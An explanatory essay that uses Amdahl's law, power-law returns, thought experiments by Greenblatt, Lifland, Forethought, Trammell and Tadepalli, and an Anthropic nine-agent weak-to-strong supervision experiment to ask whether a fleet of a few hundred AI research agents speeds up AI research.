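# Whether a few hundred AI research agents speed up research

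## The question, and how a research speedup is measured

An AI research agent is a running instance of an AI model that does research on AI by planning, writing code, running experiments and reading the results over many steps. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips can run many instances at once. A leading laboratory may be able to run hundreds of thousands, while a university, start-up or government institute with far less computing power may manage a few hundred. It is an open question whether a few hundred agents would speed up research usefully or achieve little more than a good human team.

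Each running instance is an agent, or copy, and a modest fleet is roughly 100 to 1,000 agents running at the same time. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. A fleet of 300 running for a day totals 7,200 agent-hours, the same number of hours that 900 people work in an eight-hour day. It is much harder to establish how much research those hours produce.

### What one agent does, and what three hundred need

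*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. An agent repeats the same activities. For example, an agent trying to make a small language model train faster might propose changing the size of the adjustments made to the model at each training step. It edits the training script, starts a run, waits, reads the log, and keeps or drops the change. Then it uses the record of that attempt to propose another change. If a training run takes ten minutes, the agent has to wait ten minutes for the result, however quickly it writes code.

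OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents, adopts a finer division of research from the research institute Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people chose the problems.

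Three hundred copies run three hundred of these loops at once, which takes two kinds of computing power. Inference compute is what the agents use to read and write, and experiment compute is what the training runs and tests they order use. Experiments can easily cost more than inference. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, set agents to work on a training-speed problem, experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR considers its set-up inefficient. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume that a future company would spend one fifth of its compute on running its AI researchers. If an institute doubles its agents but not its experiment compute, each agent gets half as many experiments to learn from.

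### Two versions of the question

A research speedup is the calendar time a human team would need to reach a research result, divided by the calendar time the AI agents need. The number is meaningful only if the result and the team are specified.

We can ask whether 300 agents work faster than a good human team of, say, thirty people, or whether they work fast enough to matter beside a laboratory running a thousand times as many agents. A fleet could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Tripling the pace of a thirty-person team would be a large gain for an institute that cannot hire more people, but would matter little in a race against a laboratory moving a hundred times faster than that team. The answer depends on how much each added researcher contributes, for which there are two standard formulas.

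### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, presented his argument in 1967, when people hoped that a machine with 64 processors would work 64 times faster than one with a single processor. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer's blog essay, retells the history. Amdahl pointed out that every program contains steps that must follow one another. If s is the serial share of the work and N the number of workers, then

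speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job would take one agent 100 hours and s = 0.1, ten of those hours are a serial bottleneck, which is work that must wait for earlier work to finish, so more agents cannot shorten it. A fleet of 300 agents does the other 90 hours of work in 18 minutes and finishes the job in 10.3 hours, a speedup of about 9.7 times. A fleet of 300,000 does those 90 hours of work in about one second, so it finishes the job about 18 minutes sooner than the fleet of 300, and its speedup is about 10 times.

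In AI research, much of the serial share lies in the experiments. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening any one run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Human attention also adds to the serial share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula and treats agents as the processors and human thinking about the novel steps as the serial share. On this account, a laboratory gains little from adding agents if they keep stopping for a person's judgement.

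*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, assigned in advance so that the agents had little to negotiate. In the most parallel version, eighteen of the subtasks were independent of one another, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another. Adding agents barely sped up the serial version. The parallel version sped up most, but overall it still fell short of Amdahl's bound. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested, did not fall significantly below the bound. The result suggests treating the formula as an upper limit, although five agents on small coding jobs are very different from 300 agents doing research.

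Coordination is the obvious missing cost. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds it by multiplying N by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. A constant loss of this kind does surprisingly little harm to a modest fleet: with s = 0.1 and an efficiency of only 0.1, 300 agents still work 7.7 times faster than one. A loss that grows with the number of agents is much worse. The computer scientist Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, which the blog essay applies to coding agents, charges a small cost k for every pair of workers that must keep each other up to date:

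speedup = N / (1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

With s = 0.1 and k = 0.00001, the speedup peaks at about 9.4 times with 300 agents, and 300,000 agents would take longer than one. The result for 300,000 agents assumes that every agent consults every other, which no sensible laboratory would arrange, so it is mainly a reason to split a large fleet into groups. The essay's author put their own estimates of s and k for a one-person workflow into the formula and calculated that eight agents would get slightly less done than four, but nobody has timed the agents to check.

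### The power law

Amdahl's law describes one job of fixed size. Research has no fixed size, and economists' growth models describe its rate of progress. They usually make that rate proportional to the number of researchers, N, raised to a power called the parallel returns exponent. If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

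Trammell explains why the exponent should be below 1 by comparing research with manufacturing. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Two research teams can also do the same work twice, but a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

Nobody knows the exponent for AI research well. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a penalty equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 as a company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff, and 0.3 as it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Both figures are judgements. One way to test an exponent against intuition is to convert it into speed. An exponent of 0.5 means that 900 researchers make as much progress as one equally able researcher working 30 times faster. At 0.3, 1,000 researchers make as much progress as one working about eight times faster, which many people will find too pessimistic.

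With an exponent of 0.5, 300 agents progress about 3.2 times as fast as a baseline team of thirty equally able humans, because there are ten times as many of them. A fleet of 300,000 is ten thousand times as large as the baseline team and progresses 100 times as fast. The table applies both formulas to the same baseline, also assuming that agents and people work at the same speed and have enough compute for experiments.

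| Rule for added researchers | 300 agents against 30 people | 300,000 agents against 30 people | Larger fleet against smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, s = 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.03 times |
| Amdahl's law, s = 0.01 | 3.2 times | 4.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 2.0 times | 16 times | 7.9 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.7 | 5.0 times | 630 times | 126 times |

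A hard serial limit favours the small fleet in relative terms, because it caps the speedup of both fleets at the same level. A mild power law favours the large fleet, because adding agents keeps increasing the speedup well beyond the size of the small one. But if a tenth of the work is serial, the small fleet gains little over a human team, because thirty people already work 7.7 times faster than one person and 300 agents are only a quarter faster than the thirty. A modest fleet does best when the serial share is small but real, around 1%. It then triples the pace of the human team, and the giant laboratory is only a third faster than the modest fleet.

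Other curves are possible. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning research, fits its results with a formula that uses the logarithm of the number of agents, and a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any power law.

The table also makes the small actor look better off than it is, because it leaves out differences in experiment compute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speedup is the labour speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With the table's labour speedup of 3.2 and no change in experiment compute, overall progress is about 1.9 times as fast under this rule. A laboratory with a thousand times as much experiment compute would gain a factor of 22 from the compute alone.

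### How copies differ from an equal number of people

Both formulas use the number of workers, but 300 copies of one model can also work around the clock. Greenblatt and Lifland count this as a factor of three in speed. Speed multiplies the rate of progress directly, whereas at an exponent of 0.5 a laboratory would need nine times as many workers for the same gain. The factor applies only to the agents' own work, since training runs already continue overnight.

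Copies also start with the same knowledge. An employer hiring 300 engineers has to accept less talented candidates as it goes, but the three-hundredth copy is as good as the first. A new copy also doesn't need years of training. Trammell notes that it can begin with the same context as its predecessors and read their code and experiment logs directly. He expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines replace people, but thinks there would still be a limit on how many copies are useful at once.

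The same uniformity is also a drawback, because copies make the same mistakes and tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Idea collapse occurs when parallel agents converge on the same few approaches, so that added agents repeat work. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company of 200,000 copies and explicitly assume that developers have overcome this problem. That assumption is hard to make for present systems. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one agent and found a benefit on three of four tasks, but none on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch.

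Copies of an agent can share results easily, but a copy that reads all the others' results may simply follow them. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) warns that indiscriminate sharing can make a group converge too early. It compared agents that only shared their experience with agents that also had distinct research roles, using the task of writing GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). In all seven comparisons, the agents with distinct roles produced faster code, by 1.3 to 33.9% measured by latency. So people can supply some of the missing variety by giving agents different roles.

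### Four measures that people confuse

Reports of AI speeding up research use at least four measures, and AI can produce a large speedup on one but a small speedup on another.

*Agent activity* measures what agents consume or produce, such as hours of runtime, lines of code, or experiments launched. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. But the figure is runtime divided by eight hours, so an agent that spends a night on a useless idea adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with such metrics. The word "output" also doesn't show whether a metric measures activity or progress,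 since a second OpenAI report, from November, lists lines of code and experiments as outputs alongside an index of model capabilities.

*Tasks completed* comes closer, because something has to work at the end. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But agents can finish many more tasks without producing a particular result any sooner, if that result depends on a step they cannot do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a related point using Gustafson's law, a classic reply to Amdahl based on the idea that more processors may be most useful for taking on more problems in the same time. For agents, the equivalent is doing more routine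 work.

*Improvement on a fixed problem* allows a direct comparison with people. It needs a gradable problem, one on which a cheap automatic test scores each attempted solution. METR proposes summarising these comparisons with an expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an agent improves the result at least as much as humans given the same money. In most tests so far, agents have led at small budgets and humans at large ones. If an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run uses many of them up. The same reasoning applies more strongly to 300 copies. This measure is narrow, since much of AI research has no agreed score to improve.

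*Overall research progress* is what most people mean by a speedup, and it is the hardest to observe. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public records up to August 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Seven series on algorithms, including the training speed of small models and the strength of a chess program, showed no clear acceleration, although laboratories may well keep such discoveries to themselves. Public records also show changes late, because they include a discovery only after someone publishes it.

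Kwa's note on Anthropic illustrates how much the measures can differ. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half of a researcher's work and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model puts the researcher's total output at about 2.8 times the old level (the square root of eight). Progress also depends on compute, and applying Greenblatt's exponents to account for this gives an overall speedup of about 1.8. Kwa adds that AI may write longer code for the same function, and a rough correction for that lowers the 2.8 to about two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

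## A company of 200,000 AI researchers, and the limit on useful copies

In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland estimated how much more research progress an AI company would make with a very large automated workforce by asking how much progress a company would lose if its staff became fewer, slower and less able.

### The three companies

NormalCorp is a future leading AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, nobody better than the median employee of a leading AI company, and one week to work instead of a year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, who are each as good as the best hundred people in the world and think 50 times faster than a human.

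| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

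AutomatedCorp's 50 years are the amount of thinking its copies do in one calendar year. The table spreads that year's computing over the 50 years, so it lists 10 million chips as 200,000. All three companies therefore have the same total computing and differ only in labour.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, so moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, with 50 times the working time and better staff. The workforce grows fiftyfold in this move, compared with fivefold in the first, to allow for the shrinking value of each extra researcher. Under the parallel returns exponents they assume, both increases multiply the rate of progress by a little over three (5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2). They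 therefore expect at least another tenfold gain, with a best guess of about 20 times.

Many people expect that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would hardly outpace NormalCorp. Anyone who believes both has to explain why extra labour loses its value just above the human level. One explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so losing labour hurts them much more than adding it helps. Similarly, a farm's wheat crop fails with a hundred times less water but hardly improves with a hundred times more. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without either labour or compute ceasing to matter, so there is no narrow balance to upset. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and consider the same three companies. A company that the aliens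 would call fully automated would look ordinary to us, and we know that ordinary companies get a lot done.

A commenter on the post objected that part of SlowCorp's imagined slowness comes from the sudden change in chips per researcher, and that AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit from a change in the other direction. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, while AI developers have built all their methods around a far lower ratio. If companies had always had so many chips per person, they would have automated the tuning of training runs long ago and learned to finish a run in a day. The logic seems right to me, but nobody knows how much of the slowness this explains.

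### The same year with 300 copies

Suppose an institute obtains the same model and runs 300 copies of it at the same speed. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a copy thinking 50 times faster than a human needs about ten H100s, which presumes a future where capable models need little computing power to run. If the institute also uses a fifth of its computing for thinking, it needs 3,000 chips for the copies and 12,000 for their experiments.

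The next table counts chips in calendar time. The labour row uses Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents (0.7 up to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 beyond) and ignores quality. The last row applies Greenblatt's rough rule for combining labour with compute.

| | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4,000 people | 200,000 copies | 300 copies |
| Speed of thought | 1 | 50 | 50 |
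| Quality | Mixed | World's 100 best | World's 100 best |
| Chips | 10 million | 10 million | 15,000 |
| Labour against NormalCorp | 1 | 162 | 8 |
| Progress against NormalCorp | 1 | 16 | 0.17 |

The institute's copies are as fast and as good as AutomatedCorp's, because speed and quality come with the model. AutomatedCorp has 667 times as many copies but only 20 times as much labour, because each extra copy adds less than the one before. The shortage of chips slows the institute far more than the shortage of labour does. It alone slows the institute by a factor of 19, and altogether AutomatedCorp moves about a hundred times faster. The institute is also slower than NormalCorp, although its 300 copies supply eight times as much labour as NormalCorp's 4,000 people.

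By contrast, a good human team of thirty with the same 15,000 chips would progress about 21 times more slowly than the 300 copies. Most of that gap in this thought experiment comes from speed, since copies that thought at human speed would progress only 2.4 times faster than the human team. These figures extend a rule of thumb well beyond the data behind it. They also ignore the fifth of the chips that the copies use for thinking, which would lower the automated results by about a tenth.

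Copies that think fast also spend a lot of time waiting for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that in their scenario, training a model roughly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take 15,000 chip-hours. The institute has 40 experiment chips per copy, so a copy using only its own share would wait nearly 16 days for the result. At 50 times human speed, the copy could do more than two years of thinking in that time. Copies in AutomatedCorp have the same share and would wait just as long. Copies can pool their chips to get some results sooner, but then they get fewer results each.

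### What five researchers expected

Most of the researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, expected this wait to be the main constraint. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. Each employee of their company would get 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster, which would increase cognitive labour 900-fold. The copies would run on extra computing power, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

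The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how soon several years' worth of normal AI progress would arrive. The table shows their answers converted into speedups.

| Researcher | One large project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
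| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No figure | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

Most of these numbers are low for 900 times the labour. With a parallel returns exponent of 0.5, thirty copies at 30 times human speed amount to about 164 times the labour of one person. Under Greenblatt's rule, that gives a speedup of about 16, and only one of the five went higher than that. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so more thinking would not help enormously. Another doubted that the work would divide well, since copies might have to review each other's code.

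At 30 copies per employee, a team of ten would have 300 copies, so the ratio suits a small institute quite well. The amount of computing doesn't suit one, because the five respondents had leading companies in mind. They were also a small sample from Forethought's own network. Forethought considers them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress, which makes their low estimates more striking.

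The researchers disagreed widely about whether small experiments could replace large ones. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, while Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5%. One reason to expect a large gain is that people spend much of the time on a small experiment writing code, which fast copies would do almost at once. But some methods work only in large models. For example, one interviewee suggested that training on human ratings of a model's answers might do nothing for GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model, even though it works well for its larger successors.

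Commenters on Greenblatt and Lifland's post raised the same point. One argued that research is limited by the number of experiments that can be run near the scale of the leading models. On that view, the enormous past growth in compute is weak evidence on whether labour can replace chips, because the scale of a useful experiment grew along with it. Another guessed that developers usually test new training methods within a factor of 100 of the final scale before relying on them. The reply on the post was that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model. It might use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and then run many experiments near that scale.

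The institute has no other choice. It could become very good at improving small models and still contribute little to the largest ones. The value of its work then depends on whether it wants better small models or methods that also work on large ones.

### Can better software make up for missing chips?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a broader reply. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, because AI researchers improve AI software and the same chips can then run more or better AI researchers.

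The report explains the process with a toy model that measures progress in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make it possible to run twice as many researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first still takes 2 months, but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the model, infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would prevent this.

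Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice the work of the previous one. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, so an r above 1 means acceleration. Forethought guesses that r is currently about 1 to 4, based on historical data on AI and other software, with allowances for kinds of improvement that the data don't cover.

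Those data come from years in which researchers had more chips every year, so the added chips may explain some of the progress. Forethought has several answers. More efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. Small runs can be informative about large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch design errors before a run starts and stop the run once the important result is in. It could also shift to work that needs little training, such as improving prompts and the software around a finished model. Forethought still accepts that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress, and lowers its guess for r to about 0.5 to 2. The dividing line falls in the middle of that range, so an explosion remains possible but is not shown to be likely.

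The size of the fleet does not affect r in this model, but it does affect how long the first doubling takes. Suppose 300,000 copies need one month for it. The toy model has no penalty for parallel work, so 300 equally good copies would need 1,000 months. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of copies, they would need about 32 months. Either way, the larger laboratory would be far ahead long before the fleet of a smaller institute had doubled, so the institute would do better to copy efficiency gains that others publish than to rely on its own discoveries.

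Forethought also notes that the first systems able to automate all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts, and 300 copies would do less than the work of one. We therefore can't judge a fleet's strength from the number of running copies without knowing how much work each copy does in an hour.

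### Trammell's ceiling

In every model so far, an extra researcher adds something, however many there are already. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In July 2026 he gave the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools would help. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, the engineers could test many changes at once.

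Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model,

effective research input = the lesser of (raw research input, the input that current parallelization technology can absorb)

Suppose at most 10,000 researchers can be useful with current tools. Up to that number, adding researchers brings diminishing returns, as in the standard models. Beyond it, another researcher adds nothing until the tools improve. Amdahl's law also sets an upper limit, but a fleet approaches that limit only gradually, and it is fixed for a given job, whereas Trammell's ceiling rises as technology advances.

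Trammell describes two sources of the ceiling. The first is the serial depth of experiments, the sequence of steps within a training run that extra chips cannot shorten. A laboratory could not avoid this sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible versions with today's technology would take up a space too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

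The second source is the coordination of thought. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their findings. Improving how well they do this is itself a research problem.

What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

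1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the standard models' conclusions stand.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still explodes, but later and more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

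Trammell thinks that in the past the ceiling rose fast enough that a lack of researchers was the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers very fast. It could also cause a sharp, one-time rise in the ceiling, because he expects coordination to improve when machines replace people. But that rise would be finite, so a population of copies that keeps growing may reach the new ceiling too.

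### Fleets below the ceiling

All three cases concern a workforce that keeps growing. A fleet that stays at 300 and begins below the ceiling is limited by its shortage of researchers and chips, so a rising ceiling makes no difference to it. The ceiling does limit a larger rival. If at most 10,000 researchers can work usefully with current tools, a laboratory with 300,000 copies benefits from only 10,000 of them, which gives it 33 times the effective input of the 300-copy fleet instead of 1,000 times. At an exponent of 0.5, it progresses about 6 times faster than the small fleet instead of 32 times, before counting its extra chips.

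For AI research as a whole, the limit on useful copies may be above 300. NormalCorp's 4,000 staff are an imagined extension of today's companies, which already divide their research among many people, and agents may be easier to coordinate. But a single narrow problem may have room for only a few dozen useful researchers. Idea collapse, which Trammell considers a severe limitation of present copies, can lower the limit further. If 300 copies come up with only twenty distinct plans for a problem, the limit for that fleet is closer to twenty. Trammell expects developers to eventually make copies more diverse than human teams through fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and continual learning.

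The limit on useful copies is probably more gradual than a sharp ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says in a footnote, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most divisible tasks first, so that each further task divides less well than the one before. This favors small fleets, because the first few hundred copies would get the most divisible work, while the last hundred thousand would be left with problems that hardly divide.

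### Whether more copies can replace better ones

The standard models and the arithmetic above treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and thinks it just as implausible that enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

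Forethought's second report makes this kind of conversion. It counts an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would, which in the toy model means doubling the number of copies. The conversion is easier to defend when the steps are small. Suppose a slightly better researcher speeds up a project as much as quadrupling the team would, which at an exponent of 0.5 means a factor of two. Five such improvements speed it up 32 times. By the same formula, that equals multiplying the team by 1,024. A real team of that size might never achieve this speedup, but the forecast depends only on the factor of 32, and the team size is just a way of expressing it. This defence assumes that each further step in ability speeds up research as much as the last, which nobody has measured for researchers better than the best humans.

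The defence allows a forecaster to count better minds as extra copies, but it doesn't give an institute a way to turn 300 mediocre copies into one excellent researcher.

Tadepalli's own model keeps the two apart. AI research consists of many tasks, and *capability* is the share of them that AI can do at all, while *efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of inference compute on those tasks. People have to do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of finished work on one makes up only partly for a shortage on another. If L is the number of human researchers and a the share of tasks that AI can do, then even unlimited copies cannot raise total research capacity above

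L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is 5.9 times what the people could do alone. They concentrate on the other half, which doubles their effort on each remaining task, and the abundance of automated work provides the rest of the gain.

The formula behind this limit also gives the gain from a fleet of a given size. Suppose a team has thirty people and each copy works as well as a person on the tasks it can do. If AI can do half of the tasks, 300 copies multiply the team's research capacity by 4.3, and 300,000 multiply it by 5.9. The larger fleet adds very little because the same thirty people still have to do the other half of the tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, 300 copies multiply capacity by 11, and 300,000 multiply it by about 315. A small fleet therefore comes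 closest to matching a giant one while agents still need people for much of the work, and falls far behind as they need less help. Capacity also overstates the speedup because parallel work overlaps, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute.

Tadepalli uses the model to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, which means a return above 1 on the paper's scale. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. In the model, efficiency is the tighter limit because a fixed stock of chips runs too few AI copies to make full use of the tasks they can do. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion about the whole economy, that bottlenecks do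 not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

### The experiment Trammell proposes

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, and Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided up. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that size increases.

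A large fleet of agents can look disappointing for two different reasons. Suppose 300 agents improve the training time only five times as much as one agent does. They may have kept trying the same ideas, in which case the laboratory should use fewer agents or give them different roles. Or they may have worked together perfectly, used up the easy improvements in the first few minutes and spent the rest of the period on hard ones, in which case the laboratory should look for another problem.

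The standard equation, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses, has a separate term for each effect:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The parallel returns exponent, λ, is lower when researchers duplicate more work, and β is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. A single measurement of a fleet of agents' progress is not enough to estimate λ and β separately.

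One way to separate λ from β is to let a lone agent continue until it matches the fleet's result. Both have then covered the same ground, from the same easy ideas to the same hard ones, so β drops out of the comparison. If 300 agents work for an hour and the lone agent needs 300 hours to catch up, the fleet lost nothing by working in parallel. If the lone agent catches up after 17 hours, λ is about 0.5. Each agent needs the same rate of access to chips in both cases, or the test would also measure the effect of experiment compute. An hour leaves time for only a few rounds of training, so a fleet that looks wasteful over an hour might do much better over a week, when its agents can build on one another's results.

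## Nine Claude agents on an alignment problem, and the follow-up on ten more

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an experiment close to the one Trammell proposes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents one well-defined problem and measured how far they got in five days. They did not vary the number of agents, so the experiment doesn't show at what size a group stops gaining from new members. But they included a human baseline, reported the full cost, and tested whether agents that choose their own directions repeat one another.

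### Weak-to-strong supervision

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as people intend. Some researchers in the field worry that people will have to train models more capable than themselves, whose answers they cannot always judge. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two existing models. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher.

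In the main task, every example was a pair of chat responses, and the model had to pick the better one. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better response 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling.

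The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Both models are freely available. Wen and colleagues chose small models partly for speed, and each training run took less than two hours. Some test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and others from different ones, which makes it harder for a method to score well by fitting one dataset.

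To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four training methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23.

### Nine agents for five days

Each of the nine agents was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox, where it could write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a shared store. The sandboxes didn't contain the correct labels, so to score an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR, with no limit on submissions. The agents also started with the code for the human baseline methods, which the two researchers had built.

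After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97, meaning the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. Running Claude and training the models cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, 300 agents running all year would cost about $58 million.

Several of the methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored 0.68. Another kept only the examples whose labels fitted well with the way the student itself groups similar texts, and scored 0.75. Agents succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the experiment, suggests that a large volume of cheap tests might make up for a lack of "research taste", a researcher's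 sense of which ideas will work. That seems plausible when a test takes under two hours and produces a numerical score, but it would be much less plausible if every test took a month.

### How much faster was that?

The agents got a much better result in five days than the two researchers got in seven. The research speedup can't be calculated, because the researchers never reached 0.97. They may have needed another week or another year, or may never have reached it by tuning old methods.

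Measured by labour hours rather than days, the researchers progressed faster than the agents. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of about 112 hours, and the agents worked seven times as many. The researchers gained 0.0021 of PGR per hour and the agents 0.0009. Much of the agents' lead therefore came from working more hours. These rates don't show that people are twice as good at the problem, because the researchers began with published methods, most of which score around 0.2 after tuning, while the agents had to improve on the best of them.

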